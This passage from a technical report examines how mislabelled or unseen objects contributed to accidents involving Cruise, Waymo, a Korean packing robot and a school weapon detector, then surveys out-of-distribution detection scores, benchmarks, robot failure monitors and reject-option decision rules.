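For a frontal impact with a person, the taxi would have made an emergency stop and stayed there. For a side impact, it was supposed to pull over to the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but because of an error in its map, the software didn't accept the spot as a place to stop. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the taxi started moving again and reached 7.7 mph. It stopped again only because the woman's body made one wheel turn differently from the others, which the software treated as a vehicle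 fault. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs the whole time. The software detected them briefly but never labelled or tracked them. The dragging is therefore mainly a detection failure, in the sense that the software kept no object where a sensor had recorded her. Exponent ruled out the unstable "pedestrian" label as a cause of the dragging, since an unlabelled object would have led to the same response.

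The taxi's mistake concerned where the woman was, not what she was, so a better object classifier wouldn't have corrected it. But "side impact" was arguably a wrong label too. The software had to choose among front, rear, left and right, much as the example arm's classifier has to choose among six pieces, and the taxi acted on the answer without waiting for anyone to check it. Remote staff connected within five seconds, but the taxi was already moving by then. Cruise blacked out much of the technical description, so outsiders can't tell whether the software calculated any uncertainty about the side.

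Exponent and Koopman differ on whether the taxi could have avoided hitting her. Exponent writes in its summary that it may not have been able to, and that a human driver probably couldn't have either. Koopman cites a calculation in Exponent's own analysis that braking as soon as she entered the lane would have prevented any contact. This was only just possible, because she was then 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) ahead of a taxi moving at 8.2 metres per second. Braking at 8 metres per second squared takes about 4.2 metres, which leaves roughly 0.3 seconds for the software to react and the brakes to engage.

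Cruise paid for the analysis, which weakens it as evidence. Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients included General Motors as well as Cruise, and that its report contains nothing about General Motors' internal discussions. Koopman advises readers to assume that both documents show Cruise in the best possible light. But the findings about the dragging are unflattering to Cruise, so they are easier to believe than the more favorable ones about the first impact.

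### The box-handling robot in South Korea

On 7 November 2023, a robot at a vegetable plant in Goseong, South Korea, crushed a man in his 40s against a conveyor belt. He worked for a robotics company and was there to check the machine's sensor. The robot was used to lift boxes of peppers onto pallets.

The next day, The Korea Times (2023) repeated a Yonhap news agency report, attributed to the police, that the robot appeared to have malfunctioned and "identified the man as a box". Asia Business Daily left out "appeared" in its headline, *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident*. A day later, Sarkar (2023) also left it out in *South Korea robot crushes man to death*.

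By then the police were giving a different account. CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023) quotes Kang Jin-gi, head of investigations at the local police station, as saying the robot was "a machine that simply picks up boxes and puts them on pallets", not an advanced, AI-powered one. A second, anonymous officer said it was "clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box". Security video showed the man approaching the robot carrying a box, which the officer thought had probably set it off.

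If so, the sensor correctly detected a box, but the robot should not have tried to pick it up while a person was holding it. The system had no sensor to detect that person. The Moscow injury may have happened in a similar way, with the arm reaching for a real piece while the boy's finger was still on it.

The second account is better supported than the first, because it refers to video and explains why the robot moved when it did. Neither is a final finding, and the coverage contains no official finding that the robot mistook the man for a box. The police were still looking into defects and safety problems, although Kim reports in *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* that the early evidence pointed more towards human error. Calling the accident human error can hide a design problem. A technician who tests a box sensor will probably bring a box, so a machine that grabs any box within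 reach is dangerous to test unless the arm is disabled.

### The bag of chips near Baltimore

A wrong label can also hurt someone when people act on it. At a high school near Baltimore in 2025, AI software that looks for weapons mistook a student's chips for a gun, and armed officers came and put the student in handcuffs, according to *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1,331 reported incidents involving children and AI.

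This incident did begin with the system's error, when it detected an object, misclassified it and raised an alarm. But Jiao and colleagues call that error "ordinary" and attribute the incident's severity to the procedure that followed, which they say did not require anyone to confirm the alert before an armed response. Their account comes from an entry in a public incident register, so establishing who saw the alert and what they did would require the school's and police's records.

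The label may not have had a high confidence score, either. Missing a real gun could be disastrous, so a school has reason to set the alarm threshold low. Even a very accurate system will then produce mostly false alarms, because guns are so rare. Suppose the cameras capture 20,000 views of students a day and the software wrongly flags one view in 100,000. It will raise one false alarm per school week. If a student brings in a gun once in ten years, or about 1,800 school days, there will be 360 false alarms for every real gun.

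This also affects what a score means. Suppose the developer calibrated the system on test pictures, half of which showed guns, and found that alerts with a score of 95% were right 95% of the time. In the imagined school, where almost no picture shows a gun, a much smaller share of those alerts would be right. An officer who read "firearm, 95%" as the chance of facing a gun would greatly overestimate that chance, even if each picture of an object looked just like those in the test.

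### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis to fix their software after its cars drove into highway construction zones at least 13 times, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that some had driven past signs saying the ramp was closed.

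In November, Waymo cars again entered construction zones. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November, while The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that three entered construction zones on separate occasions. Another car tried to pass a highway patrol vehicle that was holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too.

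None of these reports establishes which step failed. The software may have missed the cones and signs, detected them but mislabelled them, or recognised the closure and still planned a route through it. In describing one of its two November recalls, Waymo said that a car may "inadvertently enter and continue driving in a closed freeway lane", as quoted by The Machine Record, but this doesn't explain why. The other recall concerned intersections where a person directs the traffic. At these, a car could identify a green light correctly and still be wrong to obey it.

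Waymo reported no collisions or injuries connected with the closed lanes, so these were dangerous failures but not accidents. They are also weak evidence of how safe the cars are overall, which depends on how often the cars injure people per mile compared with human drivers on similar roads.

Waymo's cars could have a low injury rate and still have a problem with roadworks, because a car that drives into an empty work zone and out again injures no one. No one can calculate how often the cars misjudge closures from the 13 cases without knowing how many closures they encountered.

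Even knowing the mileage helps little when there has been only one accident. Quinn Emanuel's report describes the San Francisco collision as Cruise's first pedestrian injury in over five million miles. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from one injury in about 900,000 miles to one in about 200 million, so Cruise's cars could have been quite dangerous for pedestrians or very safe.

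### One clear wrong label in five cases

Only the Baltimore case is a clear instance of a wrong label leading directly to harm, and nobody has published the confidence score for that label. Three cases had other main causes. In Tempe, the operator was inattentive, and the software discarded an object's history and delayed braking. In San Francisco, the system located the woman incorrectly. In Goseong, according to the police's later account, the machine reacted to a real box without sensing the man who held it. The cause of Waymo's failures is still unknown.

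These five cases are well known because someone died, a regulator stepped in or the story was striking. A warehouse robot that confidently mislabels a hand but stops a centimetre short of it will probably never make the news. We therefore can't infer from these cases that a fifth of perception accidents come from wrong labels.

Larger collections of incidents don't solve the problem, because they depend on what journalists and officials happened to report. Jiao and colleagues took 1,143 of their 1,331 incidents from an OECD monitor that gathers news stories automatically. They gave each incident a single main failure, so a case like Tempe would have to go under one heading. When two coders independently classified the same 150 incidents, their agreement on the type of failure was 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The usual minimum for firm conclusions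 is 0.80, and the researchers treat their findings about causes as provisional.

Registers can also contain errors about simpler facts. The AI Incident Database entry on the Moscow injury lists the Russian Chess Federation as the organisation that used the robot, although the president of the Moscow federation said his own organisation had rented it. The program that classified the entry also labelled "AI" as the main cause of the risk.

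Press summaries can overstate or understate the part that labels played in an accident. In the Korean case, headlines turned a tentative police remark into a wrong label that probably never occurred. In the Uber case, Smart Cities Dive left out most of the part that labels played. It reported the NTSB as finding that the car didn't stop because Uber hadn't programmed it to react to jaywalkers. This is partly right, since the design did not allow for them, but it omits the discarded positions, the one-second delay and the operator's phone. The summary also says that the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, then immediately lists "pedestrian" among the labels it alternated between.

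Luu read five news stories about the Cruise report, skimmed the report itself, and got the impression that the writers of four of the stories probably hadn't read it. This is only a guess, but at least one story left out a detail. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists the technical failures fairly accurately, but also says that a human driver would have done better than the taxi. Exponent concluded this only about the dragging. It thought a human driver would probably have hit the woman too, but would then have stayed where they were.

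## Methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs

The example arm's classifier can't label an object "other", as Uber's software could, and it may be as confident about a finger as about a pawn. Its developer could add an unfamiliarity score and stop the arm from gripping whenever the score is above a threshold. Researchers have proposed dozens of these scores. They work well on unfamiliar pictures that look nothing like the training data, but much less well on those that resemble it.

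### Two measures and a worked case

Researchers usually report two numbers, AUROC and FPR95. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a score ranks a random unfamiliar input as less familiar than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones, so lower is better.

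A score can have a good AUROC and still give a useless threshold. Suppose one score ranks 90% of hands as stranger than every familiar frame and the other 10% as less strange than every familiar frame. Its AUROC is 90% and its FPR95 is 10%. A second score ranks every hand as stranger than 90% of the familiar frames but less strange than the remaining 10%. Its AUROC is also 90%, but a threshold that passes 95% of familiar frames has to lie above all the hands, so every hand passes and FPR95 is 100%.

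FPR95 doesn't account for how often hands appear, which matters just as much. Suppose a hand enters during one move in 1,000, the arm checks one frame per move, the threshold accepts 95% of familiar frames, and FPR95 is 20%. The arm stops needlessly in 5% of the moves without a hand, or about 50 times per 1,000 moves. It misses a fifth of the hands, or one every 5,000 moves. Only about one stop in 63 is caused by a hand. If a game takes 40 of the arm's moves, there are about two needless stops per game and one missed hand every 125 games.

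Checking more often produces more false alarms. At ten frames a second, a seven-second movement involves 70 checks, and if the errors were independent, 97% of movements would trigger at least one false alarm. The real figure would be lower because neighbouring frames look alike, but the developer still has to set the threshold using whole movements rather than single frames.

Some papers define the measure the other way round. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large comparison of detection methods, fixes the share of unfamiliar inputs caught at 95% and reports the share of familiar inputs rejected. On that definition, a value of 20% would mean about 200 needless stops per 1,000 moves and one missed hand per 20,000 moves.

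### Scores from a trained classifier

The simplest score is one minus the confidence. It needs no extra training, and researchers still use it as the baseline. With made-up logits of 9, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 0, the finger scores 0.4%, compared with 4.3% for the ordinary knight on g1, so this score ranks the finger as more familiar. The score is high when the classifier gives several pieces similar probabilities, which can happen with a normal but badly lit bishop. It is low when one piece gets a much higher probability than the others, which can happen with a finger.

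The energy score uses the same logits without comparing them only with one another:

$$E(x) = -\log\left(e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}\right).$$

When one logit is much larger than the others, the energy is close to minus that logit. The finger's energy is about −9.0 and the knight's about −6.0, so the finger still looks more familiar. Subtracting 10 from each of the finger's logits would leave the confidence at 99.6% but raise the energy to about 1.0, which would probably trigger an alarm. Energy can therefore catch a crop that matches all six pieces very badly but one slightly less badly, which confidence can't.

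The OpenOOD results fit this. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, energy had an AUROC of 89.5% on images far from the training classes, while confidence had 85.2%. On images closer to the training classes, both had about 76%. Energy doesn't do better partly because the usual training loss stays the same when all the logits rise or fall by the same amount. Ordinary training therefore doesn't make their overall level track familiarity, and any connection is a by-product.

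Other scores use the network's features. Write $h(x)$ for the features of an input, $\mu_c$ for the average features of class $c$ in the training data, and $\Sigma$ for a table of how much the features vary within a class and vary together. The Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is

$$d(x) = \min_c \, (h(x) - \mu_c)^\top \, \Sigma^{-1} \, (h(x) - \mu_c).$$

Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to a deviation in a feature that usually varies little. Suppose pawns average 10 on a roundness feature, with a standard deviation of 2, and 5 on a height feature, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the two vary independently. A crop with roundness 14 and average height has a squared distance of $(4/2)^2 = 4$. A crop with average roundness and height 7 has a squared distance of $(2/0.5)^2 = 16$, although it is closer to the average pawn in plain distance. A simpler alternative measures the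 distance to the nearest few training images.

Distance scores fail when a finger and a pawn have nearly the same features, as the dogs and cats did in the experiment by Li and colleagues. Their accuracy also depends on details of the calculation. The basic Mahalanobis distance scored only 55.4% on OpenOOD's closer ImageNet images, hardly better than guessing. A later version first rescales every feature list to the same length. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 scores on a hard new collection of images, and that version or a close variant worked best for six of eight classifiers.

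A developer can also train several networks from different random starting points and measure how much they disagree. With $M$ networks, where network $m$ outputs the probabilities $p^{(m)}$, a standard measure is

$$H\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} p^{(m)}\right) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H\!\left(p^{(m)}\right),$$

where $H$ is the entropy, which is 0 bits for a certain answer and 1 bit for an even split between two classes. If one network returns "pawn, 99%" and another "bishop, 99%", the average is an even split, each network on its own is nearly certain, and the disagreement is 0.92 bits. If both return "pawn, 50%; bishop, 50%", the average is the same but the disagreement is zero, because the picture is ambiguous in the same way to both.

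All the networks learn from the same crops, however, so if one mistakes a fingertip for the head of a pawn, the others may well do the same. Li and colleagues object more generally that as the amount of familiar data grows, the networks disagree less, even on fingers, although fingers are no less likely to appear. In their test, more training data made detection worse. But they varied only the last layer of a network, and separately trained networks may still disagree more.

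### Training with outliers, real or invented

None of these scores requires any pictures of unfamiliar things. Outlier exposure does. The developer collects outliers, such as photographs of sleeves, cups and bare hands, and trains the classifier to be unsure about them. For a familiar crop $x$ with the correct label $y$ and an outlier $x'$, the loss is

$$-\log p_y(x) \; - \; \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(x'),$$

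where $\alpha$ sets how much the outliers count. The second part is smallest when all six pieces get 17%.

Outlier exposure can help a lot. In the OpenOOD comparison, it raised the AUROC on images close to CIFAR-100's classes from 80.3% to 88.3%. With 200 ImageNet classes, it added only 1.5 percentage points on close images and lowered the score on distant images by about one point. Li and colleagues found that it improved most of their detection results but not those on handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs they used as outliers. It also reduced accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%. A chess robot trained this way might become better at rejecting a finger as unfamiliar, but worse at recognizing the pieces in a chess set it hadn't seen before.

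Outliers are harder to collect for object detectors, because each picture holds several objects and someone would have to draw boxes around the outliers. Virtual outlier synthesis, which Sharon Li's group at Wisconsin introduced in 2022, avoids this by generating outliers as lists of features instead of pictures. For each class, the method fits a multidimensional bell curve to the features of the boxed training objects. It then draws many random points from that curve and keeps only the least likely, which lie at the edge of the class. A small added component learns to separate real objects from these virtual outliers by their energy. This training also adjusts the detector itself, so that real objects end up with lower energy than things at the edge of a class.

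The invented points surround the known classes, so the method should help most with objects whose features fall just outside those classes. It can't help with a finger whose features fall in the middle of those of pawns, or with an object that the detector never boxed. The gain is small on plain classifiers. In OpenOOD's test with 200 ImageNet classes, a network trained with virtual outliers scored 82.5% on close images and 91.0% on distant ones, while an ordinary network using the energy score got 82.5% and 90.9%. OpenOOD doesn't test object detectors, which the method was mainly designed for.

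### A class for everything else

Li and colleagues tested how much the shortage of representative examples hurts a "none of these" class. They trained a small network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "none of these". The network then put bottles and cans in that class because they resemble cups, but it couldn't do this reliably for hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups or skyscrapers.

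Rashid and colleagues designed an extra class that comes with a guarantee. An ordinary logit is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. The logit of their extra class is a weighted sum of the *squares* of the features plus a constant, and all its weights are positive:

$$z_{K+1}(x) = w_{K+1} \cdot h(x)^2 + b_{K+1}.$$

A quadratic term with a positive coefficient eventually exceeds any linear term. With a single feature $h$, suppose the pawn's logit is $2h$ and the extra class's logit is $0.1h^2 - 5$. At $h = 3$, the pawn's logit is 6 and the extra class's is −4.1. At $h = 50$, the pawn's is 100 and the extra class's is 245, and the extra class's logit stays higher for all larger $h$.

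Rashid and colleagues proved that their construction, which adds an extra class, keeps confidence in any original class from approaching 100% as an input grows without limit. In ReLU networks, almost every input ends up in the extra class as it grows. This removes the runaway confidence that Hein and colleagues had proved for ordinary networks. Rashid and colleagues tested the construction on random images multiplied by 10,000. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, ordinary classifiers accepted more than 99% of the scaled images, and the new construction accepted none. Classifiers with a plain "none of these" class accepted anywhere from none to all of them.

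A camera can't produce such images, so the guarantee doesn't cover a finger on e4, whose features may be no larger than a pawn's. On six collections of images with normal pixel values, two of them noise, the average FPR95 for a CIFAR-10 network was 51.1% without an extra class, 5.7% with a plain one and 6.0% with the new construction. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from training on 300,000 random images as outliers, which both versions with an extra class had in common. For a CIFAR-100 network, the average was 27.5% with the plain class and 25.9% with the new construction.

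An extra class can work well when its examples are broad enough. Chess developers have an easier task than most because they can predict that hands will appear over the board, even though they can't list every object that might. Once the training data includes thousands of photographs of hands over the board, a hand is no longer unfamiliar, and detecting one is an ordinary recognition problem.

### Results on close and distant images

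OpenOOD sorts its unfamiliar images into "near" and "far" groups. With ImageNet and a ResNet-50, the best score that needs no retraining reached 95.7% AUROC on the far group but only 78.2% on the near one. Part of this gap comes from the sorting. ImageNet's thousand classes are so varied that Zhang and colleagues couldn't easily say which other objects resemble them, so they grouped the image collections by how hard each was to detect.

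They also found no overall winner among about 40 methods. The method with those two best results, ASH, trims the features before computing the energy, but it did much worse than plain confidence on CIFAR-10. Results also depend on the type of network. According to *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), ASH averaged 45.4% across the same five collections when applied to a Swin transformer, so it rated an unfamiliar image as more familiar than a familiar one slightly more than half the time. A developer can't assume that a score from a published table will work with a different network.

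Rozumnyi and colleagues give a more recent picture. They used EVA02-L, a strong classifier, and reported the best of 21 scores for each collection:

| Unfamiliar images | OpenOOD group | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Plants from iNaturalist | Far | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O | Far | 5.8% |
| NINCO | Near | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD | Not included | 18.8% |
| Textures | Far | 21.2% |
| SSB-hard | Near | 33.1% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | Not included | 65.0% |

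Textures is now harder than NINCO, although OpenOOD puts Textures in the easier group. Errors in the data may partly explain this. Some older collections, including Textures, contain pictures of known classes, and a score that correctly accepts those pictures is penalized. The figures also somewhat overstate the performance a developer can expect, because the developer has to choose one score in advance.

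The last row is the researchers' own collection, drawn from 2,597 ImageNet test images that an earlier review could not assign to any of the thousand classes. Two trained annotators, with a third to settle disagreements, kept the 655 that clearly showed something outside those classes. One shows a Denison barb, a striped fish, but is labeled as an electric ray. More than half show something closely related to what the wrong label names, such as a different breed or a similar instrument.

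These images are unusually hard because they had already fooled people once. Most test collections come from different sources than the training images, so a score can reflect differences in style or camera. Images from inside ImageNet don't have those differences, and neither does a finger photographed by the same camera, on the same board, under the same lamp as the pieces. But a finger is otherwise much less like a pawn than one fish is like another, so the true figure for a chess arm could fall almost anywhere in the table.

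### Comparing the picture with words

Vision-language models such as CLIP offer a different kind of score, because a developer can give them names for things they should *not* accept. The model turns a picture and each name into lists of numbers and measures how similar they are, with 1 for lists that point in the same direction. Each similarity $s$ becomes $a = e^{s/0.01}$, which greatly magnifies small differences. A method called NegLabel then computes

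$$\frac{\text{sum of } a \text{ over the known names}}{\text{sum of } a \text{ over the known names and the negative names}}$$

and rejects the picture if this share is too low. Suppose a crop's similarity is 0.25 to "pawn" and 0.28 to "finger", and all other names are negligible. "Finger" then gets $e^3$, or about 20 times, the weight of "pawn", so the known names have a share of under 5%.

How well this works depends on the choice of negative names. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight models on their 655 images. The average FPR95 was 77.8% with only the thousand known names, and 74.6% with 5,000 negative words from a general dictionary. They then had a language model list 20 close relatives of every class. The resulting list of about 19,600 names brought the average down to 58.6%. No combination got below 51%. But when they supplied the correct names of the objects in the images, the average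 fell to 13.8%, and the best model reached 6.0%.

So the models' features already separated most of these images from the known classes, and only the right word was missing. Nobody could supply that word in advance for an open-ended stream of pictures. For a chessboard, "finger", "hand" and "sleeve" are easy to think of, so this method is promising for the example arm. However, the experiment didn't include chess pieces or crops showing only a fingertip.

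Researchers are still looking for better ways to produce the names. An earlier method, EOE, prompts a language model for plausible outlier categories. It averaged 70.2% on the same images. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) instead describes a multi-round conversation with a multimodal model and reports improvements over EOE on both close and distant images. *OpenHAIV* (2025) points to an extension of OpenOOD for comparing such methods.

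### The objection that these scores answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues argue that better formulas won't fix the scores computed from an ordinary classifier. Scores based on logits measure whether the classifier is unsure which label to choose, and scores based on features measure whether the features are unusual. Either kind can mislead a developer who wants to know whether an input comes from outside the training distribution.

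Li and colleagues show that classifiers can be unsure about familiar images and confident about unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs are familiar but contain objects from several classes, so the classifier is rightly unsure about the label. Logit scores separated these photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 60%. The classifiers were also as confident about close-up pictures of stripes as about familiar images, and the scores distinguished the two no better than guessing. Across 14 ImageNet models, the average FPR95 of the logit scores was over 60%. Adding a logit score to a distance score helped with some models and collections but not consistently.

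Even though the scores don't measure unfamiliarity directly, they can still be useful if they usually track it. For plants, they let only 1.2% through. Li and colleagues also accept that training on more varied data generally helps. But on a difficult collection, even the largest model they tested lost more than five percentage points of AUROC to images whose features were indistinguishable from those of familiar images, and no score computed from those features could recover that loss. The objection is therefore strongest for objects that look like the training classes, and a developer who needs to detect a fingertip among pawns has to take it into account.

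Researchers have found that generative models can rate unfamiliar images as *more* likely than familiar ones, as Li and colleagues recount. This is surprising because a generative model learns how likely each picture is instead of choosing among labels, so it ought to rate a finger as less likely than the pictures in its training data.

A biased coin shows how this can happen. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. It is about 11 million times as likely as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. Yet 100 heads in a row would be astonishing, because it is only one sequence and vastly many others have about 60 heads. Similarly, a blank grey picture can be individually very likely and still look nothing like the training photographs.

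Even a perfect model of the familiar data may not be the best detector. Li and colleagues illustrate this with familiar numbers from a bell curve around 0 and unfamiliar ones from a bell curve around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A correct model of the familiar numbers rates −2 as exactly as odd as 2, although unfamiliar numbers are hardly ever near −2. It has an AUROC of about 85.5%. A badly wrong model, centred far below zero, ranks larger numbers as odder and gets about 92.1%. What a developer needs is the ratio

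$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{unfamiliar})}{p(x \mid \text{familiar})},$$

and a generative model trained on familiar pictures supplies only the bottom half.

### Cases in which detection can't be learned

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), which extends a 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and Liu proved that in several settings no algorithm can overcome these problems. Li is Sharon Li, whose profile used the Moscow robot as an example of overconfidence. In their theory, a task is learnable if a single algorithm, given enough examples, can get arbitrarily close to the best possible detector for every kind of data the setting allows. They found a condition that every learnable case must meet, then showed that some broad settings violate it.

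A made-up example illustrates such results. Two rooms have identical chess sets and cameras, and in both, a tenth of the pawn photographs come out as pale blurs. In the first room, the only foreign objects are coffee cups, so the best detector accepts pale blurs. In the second, children often put their fingers on the board, and the fingers also come out as pale blurs, so the best detector rejects them. The training photographs show only chess pieces and are the same in both rooms. Any algorithm must therefore produce the same detector for both, however many photographs it trains on, and that detector will be wrong about pale blurs in one of the rooms.

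Detection may still work in practice despite the theorems. Fang and colleagues note that some of the theorems' conditions may not hold in real applications, and also give theoretical support for some existing methods. In the example, the difficulty disappears if fingers never look like pawns, or if the developer knows which room the robot will be in.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reply that the standard is stricter than it needs to be. The usual definition of learnability requires a single number of examples that is enough in every permitted case. If the number may differ from case to case, several of the negative results become positive. This is an improvement in theory, but it is less useful to a developer, who may know that some number of photographs would be enough without knowing whether it is a thousand or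 a billion. It also wouldn't help with the two rooms, where no number is enough.

### Monitors for learned policies

Researchers have built monitors that track a learned policy as it runs and raise an alarm when it seems to be failing. These monitors use many of the same scores.

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor called FAIL-Detect that learns only from successful runs. Its best score comes from a generative model that gradually turns the robot's observations into random noise. Familiar observations turn into noise of a normal size, so an unusually large result counts as a sign of trouble. This partly answers the objection to generative models, because the score doesn't rely on how likely the observation itself is, and it did better than a score that does. FAIL-Detect uses a statistical method called conformal prediction to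 set an alarm threshold that varies over the course of a task.

Xu and colleagues tested failure-detection scores on a real two-armed robot that folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. In some runs a person pulled the towel away partway through, and in others the towel started out crumpled or had an unfamiliar colour. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged. Guessing would get 50%. The best scores averaged about 74% balanced accuracy on the real robot and 76% in simulation. With thresholds from the familiar setting, some scores flagged nearly every run in the changed scenes, including most of the successful ones. The researchers suggest that these successes were often slow or jerky and perhaps deserved an alarm.

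*SAFE* (2025) describes a monitor that learns from both successes and failures and is meant to work on tasks it has never seen. At each step, a small network uses the policy's internal features to add to a running failure score. In simulation, its AUROC on new tasks averaged 78.0%, about four points above the best alternative. A harder test used a real Franka arm, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each of 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or putting a lid on a pot. Three tasks at a time were held out of training, and no method's AUROC on those tasks exceeded 64%. The probabilities that the policy assigned to its own outputs predicted failure about as well as chance, with AUROCs between 46% and 54%.

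Simulated results of this kind can easily make a monitor look better than it is. In one of the simulators, successful runs end as soon as the task is done, while failed runs continue until the time limit, so a monitor could tell them apart perfectly just by counting seconds. *SAFE* cuts all runs of a task to the same length to prevent this.

Other monitors check whether a policy's successive plans agree. Kripner and Straka's policy for moving chess pieces outputs 50 steps and carries out ten before planning again, so the last 40 steps of the old plan should roughly match the first 40 of the new one. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) measures the mismatch relative to the arm's speed and smooths it over time, because a single change of plan may be justified. It combines this with a Mahalanobis distance on the policy's features and raises an alarm if either is too high.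 The two signals caught different failures in six real tasks, but results varied a lot by policy. On a task with cups, the combined monitor scored 0.93 with one policy and 0.63 with another, on a scale where 1 means catching every failure with no false alarms.

Xu and colleagues' monitor adds almost no delay. Speed matters because a slow monitor may raise the alarm after the robot's arm has reached its target. They measured about 0.04 seconds per step for their own score, against 1.45 seconds for STAC, an older method that compares many sampled plans at each step. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, which runs STAC alongside a vision-language model that checks for lack of progress. Sentinel detected over 97% of unknown failures in simulated and real tests. A detection rate alone doesn't show how good a monitor is, because a monitor that always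 raised the alarm would detect every failure.

A more basic difficulty for robots near people is that all these monitors learn or test for failure at the *task*. An arm that steadily follows its plan towards a chess piece with a child's finger on it shows no mismatch between plans, and if it puts the piece on the right square, the run counts as a success. Xu and colleagues also noticed that their learned scores sometimes depended more on simple facts about the robot, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the camera images. In one of their towel examples, a person reached in and pulled the cloth away, and the alarm came when the robot's second fold failed.

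## Deciding whether to act, wait, stop or ask

Someone has to choose the unfamiliarity score at which the arm stops, and the right threshold depends on how much worse a mistake would be than a pause.

### The rule for waiting

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a recognition system that may decline to answer. In terms of costs, the system should act only if

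$$P(\text{error}) \times \text{cost of an error} < \text{cost of waiting}.$$

If an error carries a penalty of 1 and waiting carries a penalty of 0.2, the system should act when its answer is more than 80% likely to be correct. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the exact probability doesn't matter above that threshold, since the decision is the same at 88% and at 96%.

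Suppose crushing a finger is 10,000 times as bad as pausing. (The figure is made up, and a parent might choose a much larger one.) The example arm should then grip only if the chance that the object is not a chess piece is below 1 in 10,000.

It is tempting to read that chance off the softmax, as whatever the confidence leaves over. Here is the result for the finger that the classifier labelled "pawn", with its original logits and with every logit doubled:

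| | Original logits | Doubled logits |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in "pawn" | 99.6% | 99.9993% |
| Remainder | 1 in 240 | 1 in 140,000 |
| Remainder × 10,000 | 42 pauses | 0.07 pauses |
| Decision | Wait | Grip |

Both columns describe the same photograph of the same finger, and only the scale of the logits differs.

The remaining probability is the wrong number to use in the rule, because it covers only the five other pieces, and mistaking a bishop for a pawn spoils a move, which is not as bad as 10,000 pauses. So even the decision to wait at 99.6% is right only by luck. The arm would also stop for a real pawn with the same logits.

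### The missing numbers

Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, extended Chow's rule to unfamiliar inputs. In their version, the system should answer only if

$$r(x) + (\varepsilon_2 - \varepsilon_3)\,\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,\frac{p(x \mid \text{unfamiliar})}{p(x \mid \text{familiar})} < \varepsilon_1.$$

Here $r(x)$ is the expected loss from confusing the familiar classes with one another, and $\pi$ is the share of inputs that are unfamiliar. The losses are $\varepsilon_1$ for declining a familiar input, $\varepsilon_2$ for answering an unfamiliar one and $\varepsilon_3$ for declining an unfamiliar one.

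Suppose that, for the example arm, a pause has a loss of 1 whether a piece or a hand is under the gripper, a crushed finger has a loss of 10,000, and a hand is there in one move in 1,000. The number in front of the ratio is then 9,999 × 0.001 / 0.999, or about 10. If $r(x)$ is small, the arm should grip only when the crop is more than ten times as typical of pieces as of hands. If a barrier around the board made hands a thousand times rarer, that number would fall to about 0.01, and the arm could grip even when the crop was somewhat more typical of hands than of pieces.

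The softmax helps only with $r(x)$. The system also needs an estimate of how often hands appear and a good unfamiliarity score, so Franc and colleagues recommend adding a score for likely mislabelling to a score for unfamiliarity. They tried this on artificial data, where the system had to accept at least 70% of familiar inputs and at most 20% of unfamiliar ones. The combined score mislabelled 13.3% of the familiar inputs it accepted, compared with 15.7% for a single score with the same AUROC.

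All these rules are optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) says a single threshold is no longer the best choice when the estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. The example arm's developer could require a higher probability for "pawn" than for "queen", because a fingertip looks more like a pawn.

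Checking such a small chance by experiment also takes a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 accepted crops contain a finger, the developer would need about 30,000 accepted crops in a row without one, all from games like those the arm will play.

### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

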